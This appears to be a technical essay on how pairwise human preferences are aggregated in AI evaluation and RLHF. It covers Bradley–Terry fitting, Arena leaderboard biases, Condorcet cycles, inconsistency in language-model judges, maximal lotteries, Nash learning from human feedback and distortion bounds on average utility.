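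The choice of models on the list can affect the ranking even when every pair has been compared. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that a model that beats every other model head to head may not come first in a fitted ranking, and that duplicating a model can change the ranking. Near-duplicates are common on the site. In July, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard as two separate entries, "high" and "max" (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). A model that does unusually well against Claude Opus 5 gains from the second entry. LMArena released its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can test how much the ranking depends on the list by refitting the scores without particular models.

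Arena also adjusts the scores for style by adding differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists to the fit, each with its own coefficient. A model's style-controlled score estimates how it would do if these features had no effect. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats, and it corrected for two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Correcting for screen position removes an influence unrelated to the answers. Correcting for length is harder to justify when users disagree, because some of them want longer answers. Both the Borda averaging and these adjustments therefore make an adjusted score differ from the share of voters who chose a model.

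Chiang and colleagues use standard errors that remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. These errors measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, not how far those scores are from the head-to-head results. In the three-answer example, a million votes would give B's lead over A a very narrow confidence interval, even though A would still win their direct contest.

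### Reversing a unanimous preference

A Bradley–Terry model that fits a separate score for every response never reverses a preference that all users share, because a response that everyone ranks above another has the higher Borda score. Real reward models have to score responses that weren't in their training data, so they can't fit a separate score for each one. They calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model of this kind can reverse a unanimous preference.

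Their proof covers linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The numbers below come from their construction, with invented labels. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth. 60% of users want more of both and value them equally. The other 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth. The data include three answers:

- Answer 1 has detail 2 and warmth 1.
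- Answer 2 has detail 1 and warmth 1.
- Answer 3 has detail 0 and warmth 0.

The larger group ranks the three responses 1, 2, 3, and the smaller group ranks them in the reverse order. The best-fitting linear Bradley–Terry model gives about 0.27 points per unit of detail and none for warmth.

Suppose the data also include a near-copy of each answer. The copy of answer 3 is very slightly less detailed than the original and warmer by twice that amount. The larger group prefers the copy because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the best fit hardly changes. It still rewards detail and almost ignores warmth, so it scores the copy below the original even though every user prefers the copy.

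Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the reversal as the result of comparisons competing to influence weights of limited size. Where users disagree, a large difference in scores increases the loss because it makes the minority's votes look very unlikely, and this limits the size of the weights. Comparisons that are common, or between very different answers, have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous choice between two nearly identical answers has very little.

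More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with limited parameters. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear models respect unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Real data rarely meet this condition, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully could help.

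*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often reversals occur in real data. The data come from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of those held by a majority but not everyone. The researchers' own fitting method reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same features. The features could therefore represent nearly all the majority preferences, so most of the reversals came from how the Bradley–Terry model was fitted. The researchers counted reversals among the comparisons used for fitting, so the experiment does not show which method works better on new responses. It also used fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the final layer.

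### Generalisation, compromise and blandness

A reward model can judge new responses because it shares parameters across responses, while a table of head-to-head results covers only the responses already compared. Raters see a tiny fraction of the responses that a language model could write, and training needs a score for each new one. Even for a short list of items, separate win rates require a lot of data. When Chiang and colleagues described Chatbot Arena, it had about 50 models and 240,000 votes. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so an even split would give each pair about 200 votes and a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry model needs only 49 numbers to describe the same 50 models, because only differences in score matter. Pooling the votes makes the estimates more precise, but where users conflict, it can also bias the estimates for individual pairs.

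The Borda order is also defensible. In the three-answer example, 55% of users rank A first and the rest rank it last, while 45% rank B first and the rest rank it second. A developer who can offer only one answer might reasonably choose B because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, which suits a generic assistant that has to serve everyone.

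The usual objection is that it favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example about summaries with three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | Utility of short | Utility of medium | Utility of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary has the highest Borda score, although only one type prefers it, and only slightly. The short and long summaries both have higher average utility.

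Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and the researchers estimated their utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda order ranked the third option first, though each group ranked it second or third. A moderate change in how often each option served as the alternative put a different option first. The example illustrates the problem more than it measures how often it arises, since the researchers selected the question and inferred the utilities from a model of choice. The respondents also weren't choosing between answers from an assistant.

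Switching to a head-to-head win rate would not always prevent blandness. In the summary example, the medium summary also beats each of the others in a direct comparison, by 50.3% to 49.7%. One type strongly prefers the long summary to the medium one, but two types mildly prefer the medium one, and a vote barely reflects the difference in strength. In the three-answer example, by contrast, a direct comparison favours the more divisive answer, A, while the Borda score favours the compromise.

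## Why the choice of opponent matters

A direct comparison needs an opponent, and when users disagree, a change of opponent can reorder the models. Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank the answers A, B and C differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this the Condorcet paradox.

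Now suppose that three models each always give one of these answers, and a benchmark scores them against a fixed opponent:

| Opponent's answer | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each order matches one group's ranking. A benchmark that uses B as its opponent reproduces group 1's ranking, and one that uses C reproduces group 2's. The designers' choice of opponent therefore determines which third of users the leaderboard matches, even if they see the opponent as a neutral yardstick. Whatever order they publish, two-thirds of users will disagree with part of it.

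The choice of opponent can matter even without a cycle. In the earlier example with a 55–45 split, A beats both B and C, but a benchmark that uses C as the opponent would rank B first.

### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, a scoring function can reproduce every majority's choice if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycles. This holds for any way of assigning scores, including the Bradley–Terry model. They also estimated how often cycles arise among three responses by randomly drawing the share of users who hold each of the six possible rankings. With every mix of shares equally likely, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle.

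Their main theorems concern a fixed panel of at least three raters who each rank n responses. In the simplest case, known as impartial culture, each rater's ranking is an independent random draw, with all possible rankings equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The same holds under the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. A rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. For this result, the weights must stay within fixed bounds, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

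Liu and colleagues also study how often there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response by a majority. With m raters and n responses, the probability falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the chance of a Condorcet winner, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These cycles, however, come from chance differences within a small panel, not from conflict between stable groups. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random rater prefers response i to response j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a large enough panel, majorities would prefer the response with the higher weight, so cycles would disappear unless some weights were equal. With three raters and thousands of responses, chance alone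 will produce a cycle somewhere. The theorems therefore don't show that a large population of users has cyclic majorities. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses.

Real votes contain some cycles, but their frequency varies widely by setting. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls. Ties can also prevent a winner, so some of the remaining 26% may not contain cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a broad collection of rankings. In 86% of cases one option beat all the others, and in another 8% an option won or tied every contest. In the other 6%, every option lost to some other option, so there must be a cycle. Among rankings of cities, every option lost to another in 35% of cases.

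The variation arises partly because cycles require disagreement along more than one dimension. If users disagreed only about length, and each preferred the answer closer to their ideal length, the median user's favourite would win or tie every contest. Users who also disagree about tone and content can produce a cycle.

Evidence about AI outputs is thinner. For *TASTE* (2026), five professional designers compared four AI-generated images for each prompt. No designer's own choices contained a cycle, but the majority preferences did on 6–15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with an expected 21% for random rankings. *TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common ranking and did not split into factions, because factions would push the rate above 21%. But some factions produce no cycles, so a low rate is compatible with severe conflict. If three designers had one ranking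 and the other two had its exact reverse, the majority would always side with the three and no cycle would occur.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cyclic patterns in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. It converted each pair's win rate into log-odds, fitted a score to each model, and measured how much of the variation no set of scores could reproduce. This share was 4.2%. Simulations with only sampling noise averaged 2.5%, and noise would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The pattern is probably real, but ignoring it loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Such a pattern also does not require a majority cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, all by 60% to 40%, no scores would fit perfectly, although the majorities would be consistent.

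Scores for whole models can also hide cycles on individual prompts. Suppose majorities prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A on half the prompts, and have the reverse preferences on the other half. If the majorities are equally large, each model will win 50% of its comparisons with each of the others. To test for cycles directly, researchers would need to ask many users to compare the same set of three or more text answers to the same prompt.

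### Cycles from one inconsistent judge

A single judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A more reliable judge would fix that, but the cycle among the three groups would remain even if their choices were recorded perfectly. A tester can tell the two cases apart by asking each judge about all three pairs. If every judge is consistent, the cycle comes from combining their preferences.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistency in language models acting as judges on AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses from 20 models. For each pair of responses, the judge gave a probability that one was better. Judges often favour a response for its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

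GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on about 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on about 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21–23% of prompts regardless of the gap, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for every pair. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain every cycle. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of cycles.

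These inconsistencies mostly averaged out across prompts, and Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models. The rankings still depended on the opponent. Using each of the 20 models as the opponent produced 20 rankings, and only four models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, tied when the judge compared them directly, but had win rates of 72% and 68% against Claude 3 Opus.

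The 20% figure may overstate the problem. A model counts as having changed rank if it moves one place in a single list, and models with nearly equal win rates can easily swap places. A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so some of the movement is probably sampling error.

Xu and colleagues then ran a round-robin, in which every model faced every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, after adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% with a fixed opponent to 86.3% with the round-robin. With 20 models, this means the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length adjustment had a larger effect, since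 the fixed-opponent ranking had 35 such pairs without it. Chatbot Arena also uses many opponents and fits Bradley–Terry scores, so part of the improvement may come from using a similar method.

A round-robin doesn't depend on one opponent, but its result, like Arena's scores, depends on the whole list of models, including any copies. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give a case where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B on the list, fitted Elo ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

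### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

Some opponents are poor choices even when everyone's preferences are consistent, because nearly every comparison against them ends the same way. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as opponents on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five language models each judged every pair of models on every prompt, making about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers could then check each ranking based on a single opponent against one based on all the pairs.

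With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Ranking models by their win rate against it put about 5 of 231 pairs in a different order from the full ranking. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model, which put about 21 pairs in a different order. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to compare the others. The weakest models were also poor opponents. Changing the opponent mattered about as much as changing the judge.

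The result supports Ouyang and colleagues' choice of a middling opponent for InstructGPT. The choice of opponent also affects how many prompts a test needs. To detect a 55–45 difference between two models through their results against o3, a benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, almost twice as many as Arena-Hard has. But a middling opponent doesn't resolve conflicting preferences. In the three-group example, all three answers are equally strong on average, yet using each one as the opponent produces a different ranking.

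### The policy with the best worst-case win rate

A developer can avoid choosing an opponent by looking for the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

max_π min_π′ W(π, π′)

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player receives W(π, π′) − ½ and the second loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. For a single prompt, the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability mix of answers that no other answer or mix beats more than half the time. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

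To solve the game for the three groups, suppose a policy gives the answers with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Its win rates are

- 50% + (p_C − p_B)/6 against A
- 50% + (p_A − p_C)/6 against B
- 50% + (p_B − p_A)/6 against C

The three win rates are all at least 50% only if p_C is at least p_B, p_A is at least p_C, and p_B is at least p_A. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal. The maximal lottery therefore gives each answer one third of the time and wins 50% against each. Against an opponent that mixes answers, its win rate is a weighted average of its win rates against the individual answers, so it is also 50%. A policy that always gave A would win only 33% against C.

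For any population, a maximal lottery has a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent, because the game is the same for both players. Suppose the highest win rate the first player could guarantee were 48%. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player would then have a policy that won at least 52% against any opponent. But the first player could choose the same policy and guarantee 52%, which contradicts the assumption.

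The probabilities in a maximal lottery don't have to match the sizes of the groups. If groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users, the majorities still form a cycle, and the lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Group 2 is larger than group 3, yet its favourite answer appears less often. The lottery balances the margins between answers, so a group's influence depends on how its whole ranking combines with the other groups' rankings.

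When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Liu and colleagues prove that, again leaving out ties, this is the only case in which the lottery always picks the same response. A cycle among some responses doesn't guarantee a mix. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with a win rate between 51% and 53%, so the lottery always picks the fourth.

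Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no response wins a majority against every other. If 51% of users want a formal response and 49% want a warm one, the lottery always gives the formal response. Another example in the same paper shows that some responses can receive zero probability even when all of them belong to a cycle.

The method can also evaluate finished models. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or comparison as a vote, solve the game to find the winning model or models, remove them and repeat. This ranks all the models without a fixed opponent, and models that form a cycle can share a place. Khalaf and colleagues have proposed a robust version for comparing language models.

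### Nash learning from human feedback

A policy that solves this game is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Munos, Valko and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) by replacing the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first response. Unlike a set of scores, it can represent a cycle of preferences.

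The policy then trains against a changing opponent. It generates one response, the opponent generates another, and the preference model's estimate is the reward. As in standard RLHF, both players are penalised for drifting from the reference policy, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries. For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no drift penalty, the equilibrium and the maximal lottery are the same.

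Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution reflects a divided population better than a single reward does. For example, if the three groups were slightly uneven, with shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, A would have the highest average win rate by half a percentage point, and standard RLHF without a drift penalty would always give A. The Nash solution would give A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%. A small change in the groups' shares would change these percentages only slightly, but it could switch the RLHF policy from one answer to another.

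The method is not always this smooth. When users split between two answers, the Nash solution switches completely from one to the other as the split moves from 51–49 to 49–51. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as a strength, because a policy ought to give the answer most people prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning also has a favourable guarantee about average utility when users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

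### Objections to maximal lotteries

One objection to the lottery is that the same question can get different answers at random. Two people who ask for the same advice might receive opposite recommendations, and neither could find out why. Defenders can reply that language models already vary their answers, and that the lottery mixes substantively different answers only when every answer would lose to some alternative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also regard the mix as an honest reflection of the lack of agreement.

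Randomising treats the groups more equally, but it doesn't satisfy more people. Under a policy that always gives A, group 1 gets its first choice, group 3 its second and group 2 its last. Under the lottery, each user has an equal chance of getting their first, second or last choice. In both cases, a third of users on average get the answer they like least. To improve on that, an assistant would have to know which group a user belongs to.

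Near-duplicates are another difficulty. Exact copies are harmless because they share the probability the original would have had, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose users split evenly between A and B, so every mix of the two is a maximal lottery. The developer adds a rewording of A that everyone likes slightly better than the original and that wins over a tiny share of B's supporters. The rewording now beats both answers and receives all the probability. This example depends on a tie, but language models produce so many rewordings that some could change the result when users are almost evenly split.

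A developer also cannot assume that people will treat near-copies as equal. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. The paper attributes this to people comparing similar models on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order, so the effect matters more for comparisons between similar models than for the ranking as a whole.

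Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. The best response to a policy that always gives A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A, so a policy that keeps adapting to its latest version can cycle among the three. With many older algorithms, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and computing that average would mean storing a series of very large models. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges, but only in an idealised setting with a separate probability for every response. They also tested the approach on text summarisation, but used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, so the test did not measure how well the approach serves people who disagree.

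*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with shared parameters, which is closer to how language models work. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but finds that the process may be unstable. It proposes Nash Prox, which steadies the updates by keeping each stage of training close to the last. But better algorithms can't correct a faulty preference model. If the model is wrong about certain pairs, the equilibrium will be unbeaten only according to the model's estimates.

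Even an exact solution guarantees only that no alternative beats it more than half the time, not that users like its answers. A maximal lottery exists even when all the available answers are poor. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 17.0% were for "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. If both kinds of vote count as half a win, a policy can have a 50% win rate against every rival even when users reject every answer it gives.

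## What win rate loses by ignoring strength of preference

Even an answer that no other answer can beat may leave some users much worse off, because a win rate counts each choice once however much the user cares. Suppose that two models each always give one of two answers, A and B, and that users value the answers as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
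|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.415 | 0.62 |

The 70% of users who prefer A might find its short explanation slightly neater, while the 30% who prefer B might be unable to follow the explanation without B's extra steps. B's average utility is higher by 0.205, but A wins 70% of comparisons if all users pick the answer they value more.

### How noise reveals strength of preference

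Real users sometimes pick the answer they value less, especially when the two are close. The standard way to model this applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately, so that a user picks A with probability

p = σ(β · (u_A − u_B))

where u_A and u_B are that user's utilities and σ is the logistic function. The choice sharpness β describes how reliably the user picks the answer they value more, and a large β means there is almost no noise. A's win rate depends heavily on it:

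| β | Larger group picks A | Smaller group picks A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| 5 | 56% | 2% | 40% |
| 18 | 71% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 0% | 65% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 70% |

With β = 5, people in the larger group choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out. People in the smaller group still pick B 98% of the time, and B wins overall. With β = 50, a difference of 0.05 makes the larger group vote almost unanimously. The smaller group can't offset this with a similar shift, because its members already picked B almost every time.

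Noise therefore gives less weight to users who hardly care. When β is very small, p is close to a straight line, ½ + β(u_A − u_B)/4. Averaging over users gives the same line with average utilities in place of individual ones, so the answer with the higher average utility wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* describes an older voting model in which this holds exactly. Each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the expected number of votes equals the total utility. The logistic curve, however, flattens towards 0 and 1, where a stronger preference hardly changes the probability of a vote.

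A drawback of noisy votes is that a tester needs more of them. With β = 1, it would take more than 400 votes to distinguish A's 45% from an even split. A company would normally try to reduce the noise by training its raters or paying them to read more slowly. If that raised β from 5 to 50, A's win rate would go from 40% to 65% and the ranking would reverse, although nobody's opinion of either answer had changed.

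### Averaging log-odds and averaging votes

A developer who knew how often each user would pick A could work out the difference in average utility. Rearranging the formula for p gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (u_A − u_B)

The left side is each user's log-odds of picking A. Its average over users equals β times the difference in average reward. With β = 5, the log-odds are 0.25 in the larger group and −4 in the smaller one. Their weighted average is −1.025, and dividing by 5 gives −0.205, which is A's average reward minus B's.

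A pooled win rate averages users' probabilities before anyone takes the logarithm, and this order changes the result. With β = 5, A's win rate of 39.9% has log-odds of −0.41. Dividing by β would put A behind by only 0.082. With β = 50, the pooled log-odds are +0.61, so A appears to be ahead by 0.012. Zhang and Ranganath's h-win rate equals average reward when h is the log-odds, but when users disagree, this holds only if the tester applies h to each user separately.

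Shirali and colleagues identify the same substitution in DPO. DPO's derivation works for a mixed population only if users' average choice probability is close to that of an imaginary user with average utilities. In the example with β = 5, that imaginary user would pick A 26% of the time, while real users pick it 40%. A method that attributes the 40% to one typical user therefore underestimates how much better B is.

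### Different populations with the same win rate

Pooled votes don't show each user's probability of picking A, which is why an indifferent population and an evenly split one both give 50%. If the two camps in the split population care equally, the answers also have equal average utility. When one camp cares more than the other, the averages differ. With β = 5, three quite different populations give A the same win rate of 40%:

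| Population | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| 70% prefer A by 0.05, 30% prefer B by 0.8 | −0.205 |
| Everyone prefers B by 0.082 | −0.082 |
| 30% prefer A by 1, 70% prefer B by 0.356 | +0.051 |

B is better on average in the first two populations and A in the third. If each user judges one pair, more votes will never distinguish the populations, because in all three every vote is an independent draw with a 40% chance of going to A. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answers have the higher average reward. Their proof needs only two answers, two types of user and choice probabilities that vary continuously with utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* had already proved a version for users who choose without noise. Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem to the curve that links utility to choice, since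 a win rate would always show which average is higher only if that curve were a straight line.

Strength of preference also matters when users agree about every answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two models that differ on two prompts, each better on one of them. Suppose one prompt asks about a drug interaction and the other asks for a limerick. Two people may agree on which response is better in each case, but one cares mostly about the medical advice and the other uses the assistant for fun. They would make the same choice in every comparison but want different models. No method that uses only those choices can pick the right model for both people, even with a separate dataset from each.

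### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how far a method can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. They divide that utility by the average utility the method delivers, and define the method's distortion as the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest average utility. In the 70/30 example, giving A instead of B produces a ratio of 0.62/0.415, or about 1.5. The analysis assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that users share the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

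The main tool is a pair of linear bounds on the win rate. If U(x) is the average utility of answer x and W(x, y) is its win rate against y, then

β · (ℓ·U(x) − ¼·U(y)) ≤ W(x, y) − ½ ≤ β · (¼·U(x) − ℓ·U(y))

where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. The ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, where it is steepest. The smaller slope ℓ belongs to a straight line from the centre to the point where the difference in utility is as large as it can be. The curve runs between these two lines, and averaging over users preserves the bounds. They are loose: with β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099, and the upper bound allows A a win rate of up to 71% against B, when the true figure is 40%.

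Even so, they limit the damage that a majority can do. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound can't be negative, so ¼·U(x) must be at least ℓ·U(y). Therefore

U(y) / U(x) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, the right side is about 2.5. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility, so Nash learning's distortion never exceeds this bound. The same argument works when training must keep the policy close to the reference policy, if the best policy in the comparison faces the same limit.

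No method can guarantee more if each user judges only one pair. To prove this, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang construct a population in which a minority values only one special answer, and values it highly, while the majority values all the other answers slightly and equally. With β = 5, for instance, 19.9% of users might value the special answer at 1, while the remaining 80.1% value every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, but the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so every answer wins 50% of the time against every other.

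The votes are then coin flips, so they don't show which answer is special. With a thousand answers, a method has to guess, and it will find the special one about once in a thousand attempts. Yet that answer's average utility is 0.199, while the others' is 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. Weakening the majority's preference further, and shrinking the minority to match, raises the ratio to the bound of 2.53.

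If users judge two or more pairs each, a method could look for patterns within one person's choices. But the bound still applies to any method that, when one of the m answers loses to every other by a majority, chooses that answer with probability at most 1/m. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang slightly adjust the population so that the special answer loses all its contests, and such a method can then choose it with probability at most 1/m. Maximal lotteries and the Borda rule both satisfy this condition, which most people would consider sensible. To do better on average utility, a developer would have to be willing to choose an answer that loses every head-to-head vote.

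The bound gets worse as β grows. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang suggest that a user might pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. That implies β ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. With β = 50 the bound is 25, so the guarantee is only 4% of the achievable average.

### How standard RLHF compares

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, it chooses the answer with the highest Borda score, and its worst case lies somewhere in these ranges:

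| β | Nash learning | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 to 625 |

For large β, the lower end grows in proportion to β and the upper end in proportion to β². DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The result also applies to the average utility of the top-ranked model on Arena's leaderboard, which is based on the same kind of fit. The distortion can be unbounded if some pairs of models appear together more often than others, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang worry that Arena shows new and leading models more often. Arena's reweighting of votes should remove much of this problem for pairs that do appear together.

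A limit on drift can make RLHF far worse. One construction, with β = 10, has three kinds of answer, X, Y and Z. About one user in 2,200 values Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve Z, which beats both of the others almost every time. Y wins 0.050% of its comparisons with Z, because a few users strongly prefer it, and X wins 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X would beat Y in 73% of direct comparisons.

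This would do no harm if training could move the policy to Z. But suppose the reference policy produces X and Y about equally often and Z almost never. The drift limit then prevents training from reaching Z, and RLHF chooses Y over X. The average utility of X is about 220 times that of Y, and in such constructions the ratio grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, Nash learning has a distortion of 5.

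Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy gives, and is not a basic property of RLHF. In the construction, Z dominates the data, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had pointed this out themselves and left open what happens when the two distributions match.

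Oko and colleagues study RLHF with a cap on the reward model's scores. In what they call a representative regime, they find that this method's distortion grows roughly as β·B, where B limits how far apart the two distributions are on a logarithmic scale. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

That result removes the most alarming argument against RLHF, at least for developers who collect comparisons of their own reference policy's responses, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses have more reason to worry. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers goes further than the theorem by describing the trained model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. A distortion proportional to β can still be a large loss when users almost always pick the response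 they prefer, and no method that sees only one anonymous comparison per user can avoid a loss of that order.

### Whether strength of preference should count

In the distortion results, lost average utility counts as a failure, but someone who believes in majority rule might disagree. In the 70/30 example, choosing A over B raises utility by 0.05 for each of 70 users in every hundred and lowers it by 0.8 for each of the other 30, for a total gain of 3.5 and a total loss of 24. A person who didn't know which group they would belong to, and wanted the highest expected utility, would choose B. People often reason this way in private life too. Friends will usually let the one with a serious allergy choose the restaurant, even if most of them would slightly prefer another.

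Shirali and colleagues give a formal argument for average reward as the target when one policy must serve everyone. Adding a constant to all of one user's utilities changes none of their choices, so a sensible target should rank answers the same way whatever constants the developer uses. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the users' utilities (plus a constant) has this property. They then weight users equally, arguing that any other choice would need a strong justification.

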